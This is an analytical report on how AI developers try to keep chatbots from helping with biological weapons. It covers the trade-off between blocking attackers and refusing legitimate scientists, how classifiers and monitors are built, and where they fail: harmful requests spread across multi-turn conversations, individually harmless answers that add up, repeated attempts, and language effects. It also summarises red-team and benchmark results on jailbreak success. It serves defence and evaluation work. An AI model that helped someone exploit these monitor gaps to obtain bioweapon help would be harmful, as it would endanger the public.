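Safeguards can block far more legitimate requests than dangerous ones because legitimate users vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology requests, ten of them from people planning an attack. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra allowed 95.3% of benign requests and refused 82.9% of those SecureBio thought it should refuse. At those rates, the safeguards would stop about eight of the ten dangerous requests and about 47,000 legitimate ones. The number of attackers is invented, and the real share of legitimate requests blocked is probably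 lower because testers tend to choose benign examples that look suspicious. But even a 1% error rate would block about 10,000 legitimate requests.

### Is the line too loose?

A blocked student loses an afternoon, but a successful biological attack could kill millions of people. Anthropic launched Fable 5 under such strict rules for this reason. The company knew the rules would frustrate legitimate users, but decided that the consequences of misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Its own assessments had found that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

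Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much blocking a request reduces the chance of an attack. If the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, or couldn't have used it anyway, blocking the 47,000 requests did very little to prevent one. But blocking them may have been well justified if a lack of practical troubleshooting help is what keeps a would-be attacker from building a working weapon.

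Some evidence suggests that troubleshooting and similar guidance do matter. RAND, a research organisation with US government funding, concluded in a 2025 report that leading models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development" by guiding people without expertise, according to Futurism. That conclusion seems very close to OpenAI's definition of High, yet OpenAI wasn't sure that even ChatGPT agent, a newer model, met that definition. Experts can evidently disagree about whether similar systems provide meaningful help, and for models on the market, the developer's judgment determines which safeguards apply.

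Developers also have a commercial interest in allowing more biology. OpenAI sells a specialised biology model to drug companies. Anthropic has built its own laboratory for physical experiments and bought a biotech startup for about $400 million in stock, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said the company is "always balancing" better medicine against limiting the risk. He may well be sincere, and Anthropic did block most biology in its most capable public model at the expense of paying customers. Even so, both companies have a financial stake in their own decisions about how much biology is safe to sell.

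Gounder (2026), a physician, objects in *Anthropic report* that the limits are voluntary. She was writing about five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic chose to stop them, but she thinks the law offers no guardrails if a company chooses otherwise. Her claim is too sweeping if it is about AI regulation as a whole, because the California and EU laws do affect how developers document and manage severe risks. It is fairer as a point about individual requests, because companies still decide which biology questions a chatbot may answer.

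One of the five cases shows how hard those rules are to write. A researcher outside the United States used Claude to study highly pathogenic bird flu, including how it adapts to mammals. Anthropic called the work "clearly dual use in nature" because the results could help scientists spot dangerous natural variants or help someone make a virus more dangerous, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026). Anthropic banned the accounts involved in the five cases but said it did not claim that the researchers meant harm. Anthropic could face criticism for letting Claude help at all, or from virologists for cutting off ordinary science.

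### Looser rules for vetted biologists

Developers address this dilemma with trusted access. If a company can't tell from a request's wording whether the person is a scientist or an attacker, it can check the person instead. In 2024, Anthropic described a plan to vet partners on their general trustworthiness and on how beneficial their use of the model would be (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI runs two access schemes, one for its ordinary models and one for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-science model. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for the ordinary models. Only organisations can apply, and they must prove their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. The approved uses are broad and include vaccine development, public-health work, laboratory support and supervised teaching.

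The terms also require the organisation to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has misused the access or obtained it without permission. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time or withdraw access without a refund.

In return, OpenAI offers what it calls a "less restricted" version of its services. It doesn't say publicly which blocks it removes, understandably, since a list would also show attackers what to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* gives a better idea. It describes a model that helps plan experiments and troubleshoot wet-lab work, which is the kind of help the company restricts for the public.

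Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive about biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through trusted access and has safeguards designed to allow security and life-science work. A biologist using the public version is therefore limited by its safeguards, not by a lack of ability in the model.

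There is little public information about how much scientists use these schemes. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific among the customers OpenAI is working with. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a preview of the model available to eligible organisations worldwide in June 2026. When Anthropic announced its wider support for scientists, it was building its scheme for the Mythos models with the US government and had enrolled its "first participants". These announcements do not include the number of applicants the companies turn down or the number of vetted users who later cause concern.

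The schemes seem likely to work best for large institutions. A drug company already has a compliance department and can name someone to oversee access. A small laboratory in a poorer country may have neither, and a self-employed researcher can't meet OpenAI's requirement of an organisation. Researchers who don't qualify remain under the public rules, even if they have good reasons for asking.

Vetting also doesn't prove that someone is harmless. The people in Anthropic's five cases were scientists, and the company still couldn't tell what they intended. Checking credentials would keep out most novices, but it would be much less effective against a trained biologist with a real job and bad intentions.

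### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

When a newspaper reports that a chatbot gave out dangerous biological information, one of two quite different things may have happened.

The developer's rules may have allowed the answer a novice received. In that case, the policy differs from what the public expects. Many people who hear that a company blocks help with biological weapons will assume that its chatbot won't discuss how to grow a dangerous virus, although the company may have decided to allow general discussion of it. Better classifiers would only enforce the same rules more accurately, so closing this gap would require the company to change its rules or the public to accept them.

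Alternatively, the model may have given an answer that the developer's policy forbids. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an unreleased chatbot told David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, how to plan a massacre while he was testing it for an AI company in the summer of 2025. No developer's policy allows that. The safeguards failed to enforce the policy, and testing before release is supposed to find such failures.

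Many cases are harder to classify than Relman's, partly because the developers' standards are vague. Futurism reported that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to expert stress tests by saying that they do not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". If that is right, an answer can look alarming without breaking OpenAI's main promise. But the company's rules for individual answers are stricter. A model breaks them if it gives step-by-step help where it should have given a general account, whether or not anyone could use the answer to build a weapon.

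SecureBio's test of Astra probably mixes the two gaps. The safeguards may have failed to block some of the answers SecureBio thought Astra should have refused, while OpenAI may have chosen to allow others. The 89.6% figure has the same problem, since Zhang and colleagues didn't sort the answers by whether the developer had meant to withhold them.

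## Why do refusal training and filters miss requests they are meant to stop?

Refusal training and filters miss some dangerous requests mainly because they have to classify each request from its text, which often doesn't contain enough information to tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one.

### Refusals learned from examples

Refusal training uses a limited number of example conversations, so the model has to generalize to requests the examples don't cover. This works well mainly when a new request resembles the examples.

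OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports tests of the model's refusal training without its other safeguards. The model responded safely to 96.9% of a filtered sample of risky prompts that resembled real traffic, but to 87.9% of prompts from experienced red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. The older o4-mini, which was available to the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues, scored 90.5% and 77.9%, so with refusal training alone it answered more than a fifth of the red-teamers' prompts unsafely.

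Models also learn to react to the wrong features of a request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differed only in whether the target was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a toxin or protein from a tightly regulated organism. The models' outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. A model's developer predicted refusals far better than its country of origin. For Anthropic's models, 99.8% of refusals carried the same policy code, which suggests that a filter around the model produced them rather than the model itself.

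In one of these tasks, the most sensitive version asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might well be a first step toward an antidote. A safeguard that refuses this version but allows the others is probably reacting to the toxin's name rather than to the protein the user would get.

Missing a dangerous request is more worrying than refusing a harmless one. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them on research tasks, some of which concealed a hazard. The models failed to recognise many of the hazards, while the companies' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs reached the model's own reasoning. According to the paper, refusals depend on the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology, so models refuse harmless tasks that contain alarming words and answer dangerous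 ones written in bland language.

The language of a request also affects how harmful the answer is. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) put the same harmful requests, written as jailbreaks, to models in English and Korean, and the Korean versions generally drew less harmful answers. Without the jailbreak wording, the effect was small for closed models and reversed for open-weight ones. A request is just as dangerous in Korean as in English, so a model that had learned exactly what to refuse would have responded the same way to both.

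### A scientist and an attacker can send the same words

More or better training examples would help with all of these problems, but not when a vaccine researcher and an attacker type the same question.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes the mistakes of a classifier that checks protein sequences for danger. Its three false alarms were a tick saliva protein useful in blood-clotting research, an antimicrobial peptide, and a bacterial protein studied to understand inflammation. All three have legitimate uses despite their alarming origins. The paper finds that the classifier's misses come from the same ambiguity. If so, making the classifier stricter would mostly replace misses with false alarms.

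OpenAI partly avoids having to work out who is asking and why by judging the content of the answer instead. Its taxonomy of biological threats has three main categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that this includes work on vaccines and medicines. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do an experiment. OpenAI still has to decide when an explanation becomes detailed enough to be meaningful help.

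Experts don't fully agree on what to restrict. OpenAI lists these "policy gray areas" among the risks that remain after all its safeguards, and acknowledges that some high-risk content may leak as a result. It considers this risk small because its policy errs on the side of refusing. That is a fair defence for requests near the boundary of what the policy restricts, but it doesn't help if the boundary is in the wrong place.

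Many answers also fall between a refusal and full help. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge on the most sensitive prompts and then help anyway. A test that detects refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" would count an answer that opens with such a warning as a refusal, even if the next paragraph gives the user everything they asked for.

### What a single message leaves out

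A filter that reads one message at a time can't detect a danger that only becomes clear over several messages. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* tested this with a filter called BioSafe-Guard, which checks each turn of a conversation without memory of earlier turns. The filter initially caught fewer of the conversations that opened with harmless framing than of any other kind. It could detect them only once harmful context had appeared. The early misses were hardly errors, since the opening messages contained nothing harmful.

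Anthropic's first classifiers had a related problem. One checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer on its own, but some answers look harmless without the question. Anthropic's red-teamers found jailbreaks that relied on this separation, so the company built a classifier that checks the answer together with the preceding conversation.

This reduces the problem, but long conversations remain difficult. Running a classifier on the whole conversation again and again costs more, and most of the text in a month-long research conversation will be harmless. Tests of long conversations are also weaker. When Anthropic compared several classifier designs on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get dangerous information, it cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words). Many public tests of refusals use only single prompts.

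### Harmless answers that add up

A filter that reads the whole conversation can still miss the problem when each answer is harmless on its own. Someone might ask about growing cells, then storing samples, then a piece of laboratory equipment. A biologist could correctly judge each answer safe to give to anyone, yet together the answers might amount to something the developer would never have provided in a single response.

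A classifier that judges answers one at a time can't catch a set of answers that are harmless individually but harmful together, however accurate it is. The developer would have to judge the set as a whole or block the harmless answers, which would mean blocking much of ordinary biology. Account review is meant to judge the whole set, but it only works if the developer can connect the questions to one person.

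In its ChatGPT agent report, OpenAI describes users who might ask for increasingly detailed information or combine "individually benign information across sessions", but rates this risk as low because novices in its own test gained no significant uplift.

That test is weak support for the claim. The participants took two 60-minute quizzes about producing dangerous agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. They averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one topic, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI chose enough participants to detect a large effect, so the test could easily have missed a modest one. An hour is also much shorter than the weeks or months that OpenAI expects a real attempt to take, so the quizzes can't show much about what a patient person could piece together over that time.

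### How Anthropic builds and tests its classifiers

Anthropic published its method in two papers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a model trained to be helpful, without any safety training, to write artificial examples based on the constitution described earlier. They produce more by translating and rephrasing these examples and adding known jailbreak styles, and another automated system invents new attacks. They also add a lot of harmless material from contractors so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything scientific.

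The classifier for answers works while the model is still writing. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this estimate passes a set threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, but each estimate is based on only part of the answer. As a result, the system can stop a harmful answer after the user has already read the dangerous part, or cut off a harmless answer that started like a harmful one.

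Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. A software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look at first like a complete success.

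The prototype also refused far too many ordinary requests, so the researchers trained a more practical version, this time on rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests on jailbreaks held out of training, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The 14% rate is further evidence that refusal training works poorly on new kinds of input. The 95% rate may not hold exactly for biology, where more of the dangerous knowledge is also everyday knowledge.

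The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compares four designs, with the aim of reducing the compute needed and closing the gap left by checking questions and answers separately. In its tests, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

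| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity first, classifier if needed | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

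Anthropic considers the last design ready for production. Its first stage is a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes as it writes. This takes almost no extra computation, so the probe can check everything. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. If the oldest design needs about as much computation as the one in the 2025 paper, the new system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

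The probe-based system clearly lowers cost, but its improvement in security is less certain. If it were no more secure than the previous design, testers making 198,000 attempts would still have found one vulnerability or none about half the time, assuming they found vulnerabilities at random at the earlier rate. The paper's headline comparison of refusal rates also favors the new system, because it sets the new 0.05% against the 0.38% from 2025, while the oldest design in the same comparison had a rate of only 0.073%.

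Both papers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues justify this focus by arguing that novices need reliable answers, because they can't check them, and need detailed ones for nearly every step of a long process. A trick that works on one question in eight doesn't provide that. Focusing on universal jailbreaks is a sensible priority, but it means a classifier can pass Anthropic's test and still let some dangerous answers through. The test also doesn't cover a user who needs help with only one or two difficult steps.

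### OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

OpenAI also checks requests in two stages, first with the fast topic classifier described earlier and then with the slower safety reasoner, which takes more compute. It introduced this version with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and ran it on all the agent's traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as similar to those of earlier GPT-5 series models, and the company still used two stages for GPT-6 Astra.

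The 2025 report gives recall and precision for each stage. Recall is the share of the relevant material that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

The fast classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The precision hardly matters, because a false alarm only sends a harmless conversation to the slower monitor. But the slower monitor never receives the 4% of biology conversations that the fast classifier misses.

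The slower monitor missed about one dangerous answer in six (83.8% recall), and about a third of its flags were wrong (64.7% precision). OpenAI deliberately filled this test with borderline cases and with jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor presumably does better on ordinary traffic. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent assessment on the forum LessWrong, calls the training and the monitor "moderately robust" and warns that sophisticated users may well succeed more often than one would expect from the figures.

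Multiplying the failure rates of refusal training and the monitor may underestimate how many requests get past both. Refusal training failed on 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts and the monitor missed 16.2% of its hard cases, which gives a combined rate of about 2%. But OpenAI measured these rates on different sets of prompts, and the calculation assumes that the two layers fail for unrelated reasons. A question in calm, professional language about a legitimate-sounding project could easily get past both.

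Cunningham and colleagues found direct evidence that safeguard layers share weaknesses. Two ordinary classifiers tended to give similar scores to the same jailbreak attempts, while the probe's scores differed more from theirs. Combining the probe with one classifier therefore worked better than combining two classifiers. An extra layer helps most when it uses different evidence from the existing layers.

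### When almost every flag is wrong

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. A flag is therefore weak evidence that the person who triggered it is an attacker, as can be shown with an example like the one with ten attackers in the previous section.

Suppose that a chatbot has a million biology conversations and that ten of them are malicious. All the numbers here are invented. The classifier detects 99% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It will flag about ten malicious conversations (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and about 5,000 harmless ones (999,990 × 0.005). The share of flags that are correct is

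9.9 / (9.9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. If the developer manages to cut the false alarms to 0.05%, the classifier flags only 500 harmless conversations, and about one flag in 50 is correct. The classifier now makes a tenth as many false alarms, and 98% of its flags are still wrong.

Developers are under pressure to accept misses because most flagged conversations are innocent. If the system blocks every flagged conversation, it stops at most ten attackers and draws complaints from thousands of scientists. If human reviewers check every flag, they read hundreds of innocent conversations for each dangerous one and may start to skim. Raising the threshold for flagging a conversation eases both problems, but some of the ten attackers will then go undetected.

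A second check is a better solution. Suppose an equally accurate classifier reviews the 5,010 flagged conversations, and its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's. It would flag about 9.8 of the malicious conversations and only about 25 of the harmless ones, so more than one flag in four would be correct. In practice the gain will be smaller, because the second classifier is more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the first one did.

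Anthropic's real rate of 0.05% isn't comparable to the more favourable case in this example, because it is the share of all Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the system flagged in December 2025, and most of that traffic presumably had nothing to do with biology. If biology made up 5% of the traffic and accounted for every flag, the system would have flagged 1% of biology conversations. The true share could be higher or lower, but the system almost certainly flags biologists at a higher rate than 0.05%.

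### A hundred tries

An attacker can try more than once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safeguards block each attempt 99% of the time and that the attempts are independent. The probability that they block all 100 of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. Repeated attempts may be much less useful than the calculation implies, because a system that blocks a request once will probably block it again. In an extreme case, one attacker in a hundred has an approach that always works and the other 99 have ones that never do. The safeguards still block 99% of attempts, but after 100 attempts each, only 1% of the attackers have succeeded. The developer may also ban an account long before its hundredth attempt.

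People learn from being refused. An attacker who is blocked 99% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If experience lowers the block rate to 95% for the last 50 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%. In Anthropic's red-teaming, the tester who found the single high-risk vulnerability in the newest system needed 30 hours, and probably spent much of that time learning from failed attempts.

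A success in this calculation is only one answer. A novice trying to make a weapon would presumably need many, and couldn't easily tell whether the one that got through was correct. The 63% therefore doesn't estimate the risk of an attack, but it helps explain why red-teamers and reporters can so often produce an alarming transcript from a system that blocks nearly everything.

### Scoring misses and false alarms together

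A test of safeguards has to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it answers harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for blocking danger. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) measured both in 26 models released between May 2024 and April 2025. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For each adversarial prompt, experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain. Three AI models graded the answers by majority vote and agreed with human graders about 89% of the time.

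The risk score is the average percentage of those questions that got a "yes", so a score of 66 doesn't mean that 66% of the jailbreaks worked. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model declined.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, but refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 0.6% of them and had the highest risk score, 78.05. Developers face a trade-off between reducing risk and answering harmless prompts, but some handled it better than others. Some models did reasonably well on both measures, including o1, which had a risk score of 21.69 and refused 5.2% of the harmless prompts. Newer models weren't reliably safer. For example, GPT-4.1 scored worse than the older GPT-4o on most topics.

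These results are relevant to the 89.6% figure because the novices could use several of the same models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled a third of the novices' messages, had an overall risk score of 66.29, the highest of any proprietary model, and scored 70.16 on biology. o3 scored 17.20 overall and o4-mini 22.60. These scores suggest that Gemini's safeguards were fairly weak at the time, and novices who relied mostly on Gemini may have had little difficulty for that reason alone. The evidence is indirect, though. Only 30 of the 500 *FORTRESS* prompts were about biology, all were single messages, and they were deliberate attacks, whereas the novices were mostly answering test questions.

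*FORTRESS* is now mainly of historical interest. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds unpublished prompts to the original 500, models have since had risk scores as low as 8.24, compared with 12.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *ROK-FORTRESS* extends the benchmark to Korean and to 1,235 tasks, but also covers crime and political violence.

The closest successor for biology is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. A model serving the general public should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144. The specialists varied the tone, length and directness, and left the organism's name out of some prompts, so that a model can't do well by reacting to alarming words. Of the prompts to refuse, 249 are about catastrophic harm and 149 are about legitimate research that someone could exploit. A developer could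 reasonably let a model answer the 149 for vetted scientists.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on this benchmark. Over-refusal was rare, as every model responded as expected to at least 97% of the harmless prompts. On the prompts that SecureBio wants models to refuse, the Beam model came second with 64.6%, so it failed on more than a third. Some of the models' misses may be deliberate, since developers don't all agree with SecureBio about the 149 prompts on legitimate research. Scoring those prompts separately from the ones on catastrophic harm, which no developer claims to allow, would show how many misses fall in each group.

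## What have red teams got out of models since then?

Testers have continued to get forbidden biological answers out of leading models since the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues finished their tasks in 2025. An expert now needs hours instead of minutes to break the best-defended models, but testers can still break other models quickly and with few resources.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

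The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, has the best figures on how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards. Its experts work with developers and pose as attackers, looking for a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours of expert work and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks got the models to comply with most requests for help with biological misuse.

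The roughly 40-fold increase from ten minutes to seven hours comes from only two systems, possibly from different companies, so it doesn't show how much safeguards in general improved over the half year. If the first system was poorly defended for its time and the second unusually well defended, much of the difference is due to the developers rather than to progress between generations. The institute found similar gaps among models of the same age. Some very recent systems failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break.

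The institute credits the progress to extra layers of safeguards that several companies added, and to faster work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

Most of that investment has gone into biology. Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm, so the biology-specific safeguards probably account for most of the extra time.

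In these tests, the institute counts an attack as successful if the model complies with a high proportion of requests that its developer trained it to refuse. It warns that compliance doesn't show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. However, it also reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. Jailbreaking therefore doesn't seem to make answers noticeably worse, but it's unclear how good they were to begin with and how much a novice could do with them.

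The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, a record that covers models released up to October 2025. Its more recent public figures are sparse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May 2026, reports that Davies and his team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They obtained hacking tips, so the figure doesn't belong in the biology series. It does suggest that strong protection now extends beyond biology, because the team had needed about ten minutes to break the safeguards against other kinds of harm on the model Davies described in 2025.

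### What developers learn from bounties and outside testers

Developers also pay outsiders to break their models, as Anthropic did with its $15,000 bounty. In later testing of Anthropic's newest classifier design, a tester took 30 hours to find the one serious vulnerability. The difference between this and the institute's seven hours isn't evidence of a trend, because Anthropic and the institute used different tests on different systems.

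A bounty also reveals only what entrants are willing to look for at that price. If nobody claims the money, the safeguard may be strong, or the best attackers may have had better-paid work. The prize is small compared with what a well-funded group could spend, but it makes someone who stumbles on a jailbreak more likely to report it to the developer, which can then fix it.

The outside tests in OpenAI's 2026 safety reports measure something closer to ordinary use. In SecureBio's test, the number of requests that GPT-6 Astra wrongly failed to refuse was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement by an outside measure, although OpenAI published the result and SecureBio decided what belonged in the test.

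### The same attacks on four models

The most useful comparison between companies comes from FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California. In July 2026, its researchers tested four models with the same automated attacks, which covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, among other threats (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker using their tools would have to spend to find one.

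They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. They jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. Developing an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested cost $58.

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. It depends partly on how much testing FAR.AI did, and a longer search might have found a jailbreak on either of the stronger models. The researchers also assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, they found that an expert could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's announcement includes no reply from the four developers and no separate price for biology.

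Even so, the comparison supports the institute's finding that the developer matters more than the date. All four models were on the market at the same time, and FAR.AI says that other companies already use defences against every weakness it found. Google and xAI could presumably have had much stronger safeguards by then if they had invested more in them.

### The conversations scientists gave to the New York Times

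In April 2026, the New York Times reported on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had given scientists alarming biological information. Seven specialists in virology and biosecurity reviewed the transcripts for the newspaper. According to the full report, which The Star republished, even publicly available models had helped with plans as well as stating dangerous facts.

David Relman, mentioned earlier, tested an unreleased model. He was especially disturbed that it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company that hired him, which he can't name because of a confidentiality agreement, added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. His case is weak evidence of what the public could later obtain, because nobody outside the company knows how the released version would have answered him.

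Many of the other examples came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks companies should restrict much more biological information to approved users. Anthropic's Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin intended for rodents, which he believed a biologist could fairly easily adapt to people. Google's Gemini ranked threats to livestock by the economic damage they could do.

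Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed with Esvelt about the toxin. She said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. Her objection is reasonable, because a language model can write a convincing recipe for something that doesn't work, and the Times didn't report that anyone had tested this one. But without a reported test, we can't conclude that the recipe was useless either.

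OpenAI's example is a clearer failure of refusal. ChatGPT refused to help Esvelt model the spread of biological material because the information would be too easy to misuse, but then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. OpenAI replied that this would not meaningfully help someone cause real-world harm. That may well be true of pollen, but a safeguard isn't working reliably if the model answers a request that the safeguard has identified as one to refuse.

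The longest answer in the report came from Google's Deep Research, which writes reports based on web searches. An anonymous scientist asked it for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received about 8,000 words. He found errors in the answer but thought it could still have helped a malicious person significantly. All three companies told the Times that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm, but Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including this one.

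The reporters also ran their own tests. After they used a standard jailbreak, ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus featured in one of Esvelt's demonstrations for the White House in 2023. OpenAI said it regularly monitored for such weaknesses. In another test, Claude refused questions about a microbe that threatens crops but suggested switching to an earlier version, which answered in detail. Sanderford said that Anthropic offers older models on purpose because they are less likely to give harmful information.

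These conversations prove that such failures happen, but not how often, because scientists who were worried about the problem chose which transcripts to share, and the Times didn't report how many attempts were refused. Esvelt is also a leading biologist, so he can ask the questions an experienced virologist would and recognise when an answer is worth pursuing. One of the reviewers, the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans. That is a serious concern, but it leaves open whether a beginner could have obtained and used the same advice.

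### What does Cisco's 88% measure?

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Constantin (2026) relayed the finding in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, whose headline also included "Attack success rates hit 88%". Readers could easily take this to mean that 88% of attempts to get help with biological weapons had succeeded.

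The 88% matches a figure in a report that Cisco published two months earlier. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from five companies, first with single messages, then in longer conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate, or the share of attempts that drew out an answer they counted as harmful, ranged from 7.89% to 88.30% across the models.

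That range combines Cisco's harm categories, many of which have nothing to do with biology. In the single-message tests, the models were weakest on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model that can be persuaded to use profanity may still refuse to help with a pathogen, particularly because developers have put more work into safeguards for biology. A test limited to biological weapons could therefore give a success rate far from 88%.

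Parsers VC's *Frontier AI Models Vulnerable to Multi-Turn Attacks* identifies the model at 88.30% as Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off. Conley and Chang found that switching the reasoning mode on lowered the rate by 44.83 percentage points, to about 43%. One setting that many users wouldn't know about can therefore move the same model from the bottom of the ranking to somewhere in the middle.

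Cisco's own comparison is more informative than the headline figure:

| Model | Success with a single message | Success in a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe when the tester sends one message, but in a conversation GPT-5.4 fails more than twice as often as Claude. However, all three Amazon models that Cisco tested failed less often in longer conversations than on single messages, and one of them had the lowest failure rate in the group. Single-message tests therefore make it hard to predict how a model will perform in a conversation.

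The rates also apply to individual attacks, and Cisco's conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If each attack on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 11.16% chance of success, then about 43% of conversations would include at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.1116)^4.8 ≈ 0.43

The true share is probably lower, because the attacks aren't independent. But the calculation shows how the same results could produce a headline figure of 11% or around 40%, depending on what the researchers count.

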